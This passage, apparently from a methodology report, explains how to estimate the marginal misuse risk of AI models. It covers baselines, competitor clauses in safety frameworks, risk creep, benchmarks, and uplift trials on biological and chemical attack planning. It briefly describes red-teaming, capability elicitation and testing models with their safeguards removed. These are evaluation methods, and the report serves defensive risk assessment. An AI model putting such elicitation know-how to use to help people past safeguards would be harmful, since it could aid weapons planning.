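For common crimes, the baseline comes mostly from records. Murray and colleagues built a no-AI baseline for each of their nine cyberattack scenarios from police and government data, security companies' reports, press coverage and case studies, and an expert reviewed each one. Estimating actors, attempts and success rates separately allows a cross-check. If police know of 50 gangs, each gang attacks 40 firms a year and 5% of attacks succeed, there should be 100 victims a year. If a survey of businesses finds 200, either one of those estimates is wrong or half the victims never went to the police.

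Records rarely separate harm by type of actor. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 100 attacks in a year, and investigators trace 60 to gangs and 20 to other attackers but can't trace the rest. The background harm from gangs is then between 60 and 80 attacks, and the assessor should keep that range instead of guessing who carried out the other 20.

Expert review catches some mistakes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of data, and the test could not reveal errors he shared with the people who made the estimates.

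A no-AI baseline also gets harder to measure every year. Murray and colleagues mostly used statistics from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. More recent crime figures include whatever AI has contributed, so they can't serve as a no-AI baseline. But the older figures go out of date. If gangs would have gone from 100 victims to 110 anyway because more firms had moved their business online, a baseline of 100 would wrongly attribute the extra 10 to AI. Figures from 2023 are only evidence of how much harm would happen today without AI, so assessors should state how they projected them forward.

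### Where the record is almost empty

There may be no past cases of the worst harms. If conditions stayed the same, fifty years without a certain kind of attack rules out a yearly chance above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues treat the recent lack of biological attacks as setting an upper bound of this kind. One attack in a fifty-year period would suggest a rate of 2% a year, but would be compatible with anything from about 0.05% to 11%.

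Subtracting an upper bound on background harm from the total risk can understate the risk a model adds, while multiplying the bound errs on the side of caution. Suppose the assessor has good reason to think that a model would at most double the 6% chance. The model then adds at most 6 percentage points, and if the true background risk is below 6%, this figure overstates the added risk. Now suppose the assessor estimates the total risk with the model at 7%, subtracts 6% and reports that the model adds 1 percentage point. The true background risk could be close to zero, in which case the model adds nearly 7 points.

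Assessors can get more data by counting failed and foiled attempts as well as successes. The failures also show where attackers got stuck, which helps assessors judge later what a model would add. Milder attacks of the same kind are another source, though a group that can poison a few dozen people may be far from able to start an epidemic. There may also be good records for a single step of the scenario, such as the theft of dangerous materials, even if nobody has completed the whole attack. Experts must estimate the rest. The assessor should then test both ends of the experts' range, because if the release would be unacceptable at both, the baseline doesn't need to be more precise.

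### A framework that began with open models

Much current practice comes from a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers showed that these models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims were true, but the two sides compared the models with different baselines.

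Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for analysing the marginal risk of open models, relative to older technology, closed models or some other reference point. They worked through two cases:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Altering photographs into sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including the actors and their resources | Individual hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit. | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures. |
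| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools for this. | People used Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images. |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies use layers of security and pay people who report flaws. | Online platforms can remove the images, but the software is already widespread. |
| 4. Give the evidence of marginal risk | The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open model. | Open models had already caused real harm, and let non-experts make images of a specific person. |
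| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. | It is hard, because the models can run on a phone or laptop. |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the tools and will invest in using them. | People will go on misusing models that are already out, whatever safeguards later ones have. |

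They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. The first conclusion is now old. Murray and colleagues report that a leading model solved 12.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench in May 2024, and that Claude 4.5 later solved 60%. The framework has lasted better than that conclusion because its sixth step records which assumptions to check again.

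Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as voice-cloning scams, disinformation or biological weapons. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. An incomplete study also can't show that the marginal risk is small.

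The framework has limits that its authors acknowledged. It provides no way to weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. Some defences also need several companies to cooperate, and an analysis can identify that need but cannot make them cooperate.

Others took up the idea within months. The proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), summarised all six steps. By June 2025, companies were using marginal risk to help decide which dangers to worry about. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, puts heightened marginal risk first among the features that make a danger suitable for companies' safety frameworks. Kapoor and colleagues were asking what open release adds,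 but companies now apply the idea to closed models as well, and sometimes compare their own models with competitors'.

### Choosing what to compare with

The new model in the ransomware example adds 30 victims to the 100 that gangs would extort with no AI, or 10 to the 120 they would extort with last year's models. If a rival company had just published a similar model with weak safeguards, gangs would extort 128 victims anyway, and the new model would add only 2.

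*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to. People were already using chatbots in 2023, so an assessor who picks that year for a pre-AI baseline should list which tools the baseline includes.

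A pre-AI baseline has the advantage of capturing all the harm AI has added, and it doesn't change when somebody releases another model. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Assessors can account for changing threats by updating the no-AI projection. Competition is a reason for a developer to act differently on the result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. A better objection is that withholding the new model wouldn't prevent all 30 extra extortions, because attackers would still have last year's models.

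A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. This is the easiest comparison to do well, because the developer can run the same tests on both and knows how people misused the older one. It is a good way to find out what has changed. But if the older model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could switch it off, so the harm it does is not harm that would happen anyway. A developer that includes this harm in the baseline is using its earlier release to excuse the new one.

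Using all publicly available models as the baseline avoids part of this problem because it covers what attackers can get. Nobody can recall an open model, so its effects belong in any forecast of the world without the new release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable, but warns that relying on them as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It argues that developers of open models, in particular, should never make a release depend on how it compares with their previous open release. This seems right, because an open model permanently joins the baseline when it is released, so each release would make the next one easier to justify.

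The baseline can also depend on other companies' choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's risk assessment for considering what a model adds to available tools, including other companies' open models. Microsoft's conclusion therefore depends partly on how much risk those companies were willing to take.

It makes sense to report two figures. The increase in harm over a world without modern AI shows whether the total is becoming intolerable. The increase over what each type of actor could do with the tools it could actually obtain otherwise shows how much difference this developer can make. In the example, the first figure is 30 and the second is either 10 or 2. A reader who sees only the 2 could easily think that AI-assisted extortion is a minor problem.

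### Lowering safeguards to match a competitor

The most disputed comparison is with a competitor's model, because companies have written it into rules about their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) studied these rules for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research non-profit. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

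The clauses vary a great deal. Amazon's mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. OpenAI's allows it to reduce safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that in such a case the increase in risk due to Anthropic would be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

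The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get everything they need from an unguarded model, a second company's safeguards may cost money and annoy its customers without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but object that a company would first have to establish three things, all of them difficult.

The company needs to know that the other model is as capable as its own. Anthropic wasn't certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold when it released the model, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. The company also needs to know that the other model's safeguards are weaker, but competitors keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model. If the company is wrong about either, it may lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

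Finally, the company needs to show that lowering its own safeguards won't raise the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold. Attackers must know about the other model, since a would-be poisoner who knows only about the company's chatbot is still hindered when it refuses to help. They must also be able to switch models easily and gain nothing from using the two together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

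Letting each company match the weakest safeguards in the industry would create bad incentives even if information were perfect, because the least responsible company would set the standard for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same reasoning could extend to models that don't exist yet, in which case each company would take risks partly because it expects the others to.

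Comparison with existing technology can also set a stricter standard. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this rule has to keep up with good practice, whereas a competitor clause may let a company lower its standards to match a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

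They also describe a legal difficulty, using the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four would still have caused the disease. By that reasoning no mine added any risk, even though the worker is dying from asbestos exposure. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. The same problem arises if five AI companies release equally dangerous models, because each model has zero marginal risk compared with the other four. Comparing the models with a baseline of no modern AI would detect the risk that comparing them with each other misses.

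Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the rewritten policy also commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk. Reporting both is better than reporting marginal risk alone, because readers can see when a small marginal risk adds to a large overall risk.

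### How small additions accumulate

Suppose each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it. The first takes the gangs from 100 victims a year to 110, the second from 110 to 121, and the tenth from about 236 to 259:

100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259

If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the risk that existed just before them, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, though no developer reports an increase of more than 10%. A rule against any release that adds over 15% would allow all ten but block a single model that caused the same total increase. A developer could therefore get a large increase past the rule by releasing it in small steps. Five companies that each release two models a year would complete the sequence in twelve months.

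The Frontier Model Forum calls this build-up of risk across releases "risk creep". It happens only if each release adds risk, since a model that only matches what attackers already have leaves the total unchanged. A post-AI baseline misses the build-up because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A limit on the cumulative increase would catch it. If the ceiling were 150, or 50% above the original level, the fourth release would pass by bringing the total to 146, and the fifth would fail by bringing it to 161. The fifth developer might fairly complain that its model raised the total by no larger a percentage than the others did. Regulators would then have to choose between blocking the fifth release and making all five companies tighten their safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the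 time it becomes unacceptably high, which suggests that all five should tighten their safeguards.

### Why percentages mislead

How much harm a percentage increase adds depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, and gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. If a type of fraud costs $10 billion a year, a model that makes it 1% worse adds $100 million in losses. A model that doubles a fraud costing $50,000 a year adds $50,000, which is one two-thousandth as much, even though the percentage increase is a hundred times larger.

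It doesn't follow that doubling a tiny harm is always unimportant. Suppose that one poisoning every ten years kills five people, an average of 0.5 deaths a year. A model that doubles the number of poisonings and changes nothing else adds another 0.5 deaths a year. But suppose that one in 1,000 of the additional attacks uses something contagious and kills a million people. The model still adds only one attack every ten years, but the expected number of additional deaths is now about 100 a year:

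0.1 attacks × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 deaths = 100 deaths

Nearly all of that comes from an event that would happen about once in 10,000 years, so the historical average does not include it. An assessor should therefore check whether a model changes the worst attack an actor could carry out, as well as how often the actor attacks. If the background harm is zero, the percentage is undefined, so only the absolute figure is available.

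### When to subtract substitutes and better defences

Some attackers who use a new model would have succeeded without it. Suppose investigators find that attackers used a new model in 50 successful extortions. If 40 of those would have succeeded anyway with last year's models, the new model accounts for only the other 10. That number can't be calculated from misuse logs alone, because they record how many attackers used the model but not what they would have done without it.

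An assessor may subtract an attack on these grounds only if the actor knew of another tool, could obtain and use it, and would have done about as much damage with it. The conditions that Williams and colleagues set for competitors also apply to older tools. If 8 of the 40 gangs had never heard of the alternatives or couldn't get them to work, the model accounts for 18 victims. Kapoor and colleagues note that a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. That is fair for somebody who only needs the facts, but less convincing for a novice with many follow-up questions that they can't get answers to from Wikipedia.

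Substitution also depends on the type of actor. A state with its own programmers can probably replace any one model, but an amateur may give up. Subtracting the same share of harm for both would understate what the model does for the amateur. The substitute has to be outside the developer's control, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't count harm from an old model it could switch off in the baseline.

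Better defences can reduce the harm too. Kapoor and colleagues include them in the fifth step, and cite work in which language models improved a tool that searches software for flaws by feeding it unusual inputs. An assessor who allows for substitution by attackers has to do the same for defenders, and subtract only the harm they would not have prevented without the new model. Suppose the estimate of 130 victims ignores defence, and software companies use the new model to fix flaws that would have led to 15 of those extortions. If the companies would have prevented 12 of those extortions anyway with last year's models, the new model prevents only 3 more, and it adds 7 victims instead of 10. Subtracting all 15 would wrongly suggest that the model reduces the number of victims.

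The defence must also protect the same victims from the same attack, and do so in time. A fix that reaches large banks in a week may not reach a small hospital for a year, which leaves the hospital exposed to the gangs in the meantime. A promised defence doesn't count until it works. Other benefits, such as new medicines or cheaper software, may be excellent reasons to release a model and should be weighed in that decision, but subtracting them from the number of extortions would produce a figure that no longer measures misuse.

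## Judging what the model adds for each type of actor

The extortion gangs in the ransomware example can't take on many more victims because they have too few negotiators. A new model would remove that obstacle only if it could negotiate with a victim, did so well enough to bring in payments, and reached gangs that wanted to use it this way. These conditions match the questions of plausibility, performance and observed use in Goldstein and Sastry's framework. An assessor should ask these questions about each step of a scenario separately, because a model that negotiates well may be useless for breaking into a network.

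### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Testers pretend to be the gang, try different instructions and tools, and see whether the model ever talks a mock victim into paying. A single success is enough to establish plausibility. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a near miss if extra training or better tools could turn it into a success. Either result reduces uncertainty about whether the task is feasible, but a gang still might not benefit, since the model might fail 99 times out of 100 or do no better than a script the gang already has. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the researchers hadn't compared the chatbot with a search engine.

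Performance covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the model does the task, compared with the tools in the baseline. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Someone faking public opinion could therefore replace slow human writing with cheap AI writing and get almost as many replies. Measurements like this reduce uncertainty about how useful a model is, but not about who will try the attack or how well it will work once the targets start checking where their letters come from.

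For observed use, assessors check the developer's records, journalists' investigations and incident databases to find out what people did with the model, who they were and how often they did it. The findings may differ from what testing alone would suggest. In the 1980s, US analysts worried that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if encryption source code became public, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide.

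Observed use is direct evidence of what people want to do, but it misses attackers who stay hidden, and people who ignored last year's model may want to use this year's. Investigators have already recorded criminals using AI, so this question is easier to answer for criminal gangs than for a group that wants mass death and may attempt only one attack. The framework also covers only the likelihood of misuse, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so the assessor still has to work out the severity from the scenario.

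### Benchmarks and expert testers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that is inexpensive to run and that developers can repeat on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the hardest benchmarks in biology, covers problems from laboratory work with viruses. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, while the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 48.3%.

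These scores are hard to translate into risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very ambiguous. Epoch AI also found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public benchmarks of this kind. Once that happens, developers can't use a benchmark to distinguish a model that is slightly better than experts from one that is far better.

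Benchmarks test a model without an attacker using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that experts write the questions in technical language. Someone without training might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A high score is therefore better evidence of what trained attackers could get from a model than of what amateurs could.

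In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question the model at length. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte did this with Claude Opus 4 over three days, using both the standard model and a version trained only to be helpful. According to Anthropic, they noted substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a biological weapon, and critical errors that would stop many actors from succeeding. An amateur might not have got as far, because specialists can spot mistakes and ask good follow-up questions.

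Red-teaming can help establish that misuse is plausible, but it is a poor way to measure uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that these exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, and that testers rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that failing to find dangerous abilities in a model is reassuring only if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing them out. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match national governments. A developer can help by giving evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, but this advantage disappears if attackers can download or steal the weights.

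### Anthropic's planning trial

To measure uplift, researchers need similar groups to attempt the same task with and without the model. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and some could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contracting firms. Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

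The control group scored 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, and the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13. Anthropic reports these scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control group's, below the threshold of 2.8 times for its stronger set of safeguards. Every plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

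Opus 4 scored below the threshold of a 2.8-times gain, but the trial was too small to show that the model's real effect was below the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so a 2.8-times gain would be a score of 70%, which is within the margin of 50% to 76% around Opus 4's score. Even if the control group's 25% were exactly right, the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 3 times.

Like a percentage increase in harm, the ratio depends on the baseline. When the control group scores 25%, a perfect plan is only a fourfold gain. If that group, using the internet alone, improved to 40%, a perfect plan would be only a 2.5-fold gain, and no model could reach the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it is easy to understand. When the control group scores zero, any gain is infinite, and they suggest treating the result as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.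 It seems safer to set a threshold for the score as well as for the gain.

In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic used the result for Opus 4 as evidence about Opus 4.6 because it had not repeated the trial on the newer model. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to work out whether lighter safeguards are enough. This is a reasonable way to spend money if the newest models will get the stronger safeguards anyway, but it means Anthropic has not measured the gain from Opus 4.6 on this task.

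### Three larger studies

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, studied novices in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

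| Study | Participants | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Leading models of June to August 2025 | 5.2% finished the main tasks with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Mostly models of early to mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
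| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people, most with a little relevant education | One unnamed model before its release | The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks, without instructions or human help, on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the three main tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

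People with models did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step, and 69% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large gain from those models in the laboratory, but compatible with a modest gain or none.

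Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Their figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them. On one molecular biology test, the average score was 25% for novices with models and 49% for the best model alone, so many participants would have scored higher by copying that model's answers.

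On one task, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and models gave no gain. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that having the paper spared both groups the search for relevant information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

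In Amazon's study, some participants wrote a plan with the model and others wrote one without it, some of whom later used the model to improve their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the grading scale. Biological plans improved least. Yet experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted biological plans, and 69% of the chemical ones, contained expert-level instruction. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than a search engine would.

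Anthropic's and Amazon's results are harder to reconcile, because both studies graded written plans for biological attacks. The studies used different models, participants and grading, and Amazon's participants had six hours for a first plan, while Anthropic's had two days. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND trial, with 15 teams and models from summer 2023, which found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Anthropic attributes the change since then to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but an assessor shouldn't apply a figure like 2.53 from one study to a different kind of plan or participant.

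There is much less evidence about experts. Gupta and colleagues list two trials from 2024 that included experts. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain, and Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant gain. Both models are now very old. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so the company now asks whether models can replace or accelerate expert researchers. The review urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants. That seems right, because the newer question is about experts and most of the large trials recruited novices.

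### Why a better score is not a successful attack

A plan can score 63% and still have no chance of working if it contains one fatal mistake. Correcting that mistake might add only a few points to the score but make the attack possible. Anthropic gives three further reasons why it is hard to predict real attacks from test results: nobody knows how skilled the attackers are, experts disagree about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

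Real attackers may be more or less capable than the people in a trial. Four-fifths of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. An angry group of three may have less scientific education, or may include a laboratory technician. Trial participants also have a stocked laboratory and no reason to fear the police. Hong and colleagues' trial did not include buying materials or setting up the laboratory, and these steps could stop a real group. But a real group can keep trying after eight weeks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

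Tacit knowledge is hands-on knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells by sight. If it is essential, a chatbot's written advice will help much less in a laboratory than on a computer. The laboratory trial partly supports this view, since few people finished and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. In a small pilot in 2024, Anthropic also found no gain from Claude among eight people doing basic laboratory work, but they all did surprisingly well. If tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than experts thought, novices are more capable both with and without a model. That raises the background risk and means a model's advice could get them further.

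The substitute tasks may be easier than the real ones. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the DNA work and let people attempt steps separately, though an attacker would have to combine them. But a narrow test can also miss a route that a real attacker would find. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones. This would expose bad substitutes, but nobody can ethically test whether performance on a harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

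Grading plans that nobody carries out adds another source of error. In the Amazon study, technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while specialists in terrorist operations gave them 25%. An assessor who used only one panel could overestimate or underestimate the chance by a factor of more than three.

Testers may also fail to draw out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Novices have the same problem. In the laboratory trial, participants with models had received only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Better tools or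 more practice could have increased the gain.

Testing can also exaggerate how much a model would help a real attacker, because testers often use models without safeguards, while an amateur may face refusals. The size of the exaggeration depends on how hard the safeguards are to get past. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so the exaggeration was probably small for those models.

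### Reading a result for each type of actor

If a trial finds no significant effect, the model may add nothing, or the trial may have been too small to detect what it adds. Before the trial, the assessor should decide the smallest gain that would matter, and record "little uplift" only if the interval rules out a gain that large. The interval for Hong and colleagues' laboratory result extends up to 2.62, which would be reassuring if only a fivefold gain mattered, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, but would leave the question open if a doubling mattered.

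Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain of concern. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, like the one in the Amazon study, can hide real dangers. In a test for weapons assistance, missing a real effect is usually worse than reporting a false one, which is the error researchers worry about in most of science.

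A positive trial result shows that the model helps people like those in the trial with the step they attempted. That help matters to an actor only if that step was holding the actor back. Suppose a test finds that a model doubles the number of deceptive emails a gang can write. If the gang already has more victims than it can negotiate with, the number of completed extortions won't change. If a later version of the model can also negotiate, both improvements start to matter.

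The two kinds of result therefore need different treatment for different actors:

| Actor | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and untrained groups | Record little uplift if the trial used similar people, gave them good tools and ruled out the smallest gain of concern. | Count the gain at that step, then check whether a lack of money, materials or practical skill still stops them. |
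| People with some relevant training | Leave the uplift unknown if the trial used only novices. | Use a gain among novices as a rough starting point, and test people with the right training. |
| Professional criminal groups | Treat it as weak evidence unless the testers had tools and time comparable to a gang's, and check it against recorded use. | Ask whether the model saves labour at the step that limits the number of victims. |
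| States and their contractors | Take very little reassurance from it, because their specialists may get more from the model than the testers did. | Subtract what their specialists could already do, and look for savings in time or staff and for abilities that are new even to experts. |

People with some training are the easiest to overlook. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more than a little education in the relevant science because they considered such people already able to plan or carry out an attack. That assumption is too simple for someone who can do half the steps and needs help with the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they compared participants with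 more and less experience growing cells, but nearly all the participants were beginners.

For states, the assessor usually has to argue from evidence outside the tests, such as what a weapons programme's specialists already know. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sophisticated actors may not bother to draw out a model's full ability while they can do the work more easily themselves. They add that this could change if a model exceeds human ability or automates attacks on a large scale. An assessor who records "little uplift" for a state should therefore list the tasks that its own specialists still do better than the model.

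Each entry should also give the model's date. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by late 2026 the newest model in their trial was more than a year old. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, so that developers can predict a new model's uplift without running another trial. This would need many comparable trials, but the existing ones measure different things. Until such trials exist, an assessor can usually apply a positive result to a newer model that is at least as capable and as easy to obtain. The assessor should stop relying on a null result for an older model when a substantially better one appears.

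## Combining the pieces into a bound

By this stage an assessor has rough values or limits for the four quantities into which Murray and colleagues break each attack scenario. Multiplying them for each type of actor and adding up the results gives the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × d₁) + (N₂ × a₂ × p₂ × d₂) + …

For each type, N is the number of actors, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the damage from a success. Nobody has exact values for all of these, but limits on them are often enough to settle a decision.

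### Multiplying ranges

Suppose a country has 40 to 60 extortion gangs, each attacks 20 to 50 firms a year, 4% to 6% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $50,000 to $200,000. Multiplying the low ends gives 32 victims and $1.6 million in losses a year. Multiplying the high ends gives 180 victims and $36 million. The high loss estimate is more than 22 times the low one, although no single quantity varies by more than a factor of four. A regulator who will tolerate annual losses of $50 million can still conclude that the risk is acceptable, because even the high estimate is below that limit.

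The upper figure holds however the four quantities are related, as long as each limit applies to every gang. Limits on averages are not enough. As with capacity and intent, the product of the averages is too low if the gangs that attack most often also succeed most often.

It is better to bound marginal risk directly than to subtract one range from another, which can give a needlessly wide answer. Suppose gangs would extort 100 to 200 firms without the model and 110 to 220 with it. Going by the ranges alone, the model might add as many as 120 victims. But if the ranges are wide only because nobody knows how many gangs exist, and the model increases the number of victims by 10% however many gangs there are, it adds 10 to 20.

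Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range for each quantity, then run a simulation that draws a value for each, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results usually cluster well inside the extremes, because independent draws are rarely all high at once. But the actual quantities may all be high for the same reason. For example, if the police lose control of ransomware, there may be more gangs, more attempts and more successes in the same year.

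*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) notes that analysts have often dealt with such links by assuming the quantities are independent. It proposes two alternatives. If analysts know something about how the quantities move together, they can describe it with a formula called a copula. Otherwise, they can calculate limits that hold for any relationship, which are wider but don't depend on a guess.

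### A chain of necessary steps

An attack that requires several steps is never more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Suppose an attack by a small group has three necessary steps, and the assessor has argued that such groups would succeed at the first at most 30% of the time, at the second at most 10% and at the third at most 50%. The whole attack can then succeed at most 10% of the time, because every successful attack includes success at the second step.

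It is tempting to multiply the three limits, which gives 1.5%. This is valid only if each limit also holds for groups that have completed the earlier steps:

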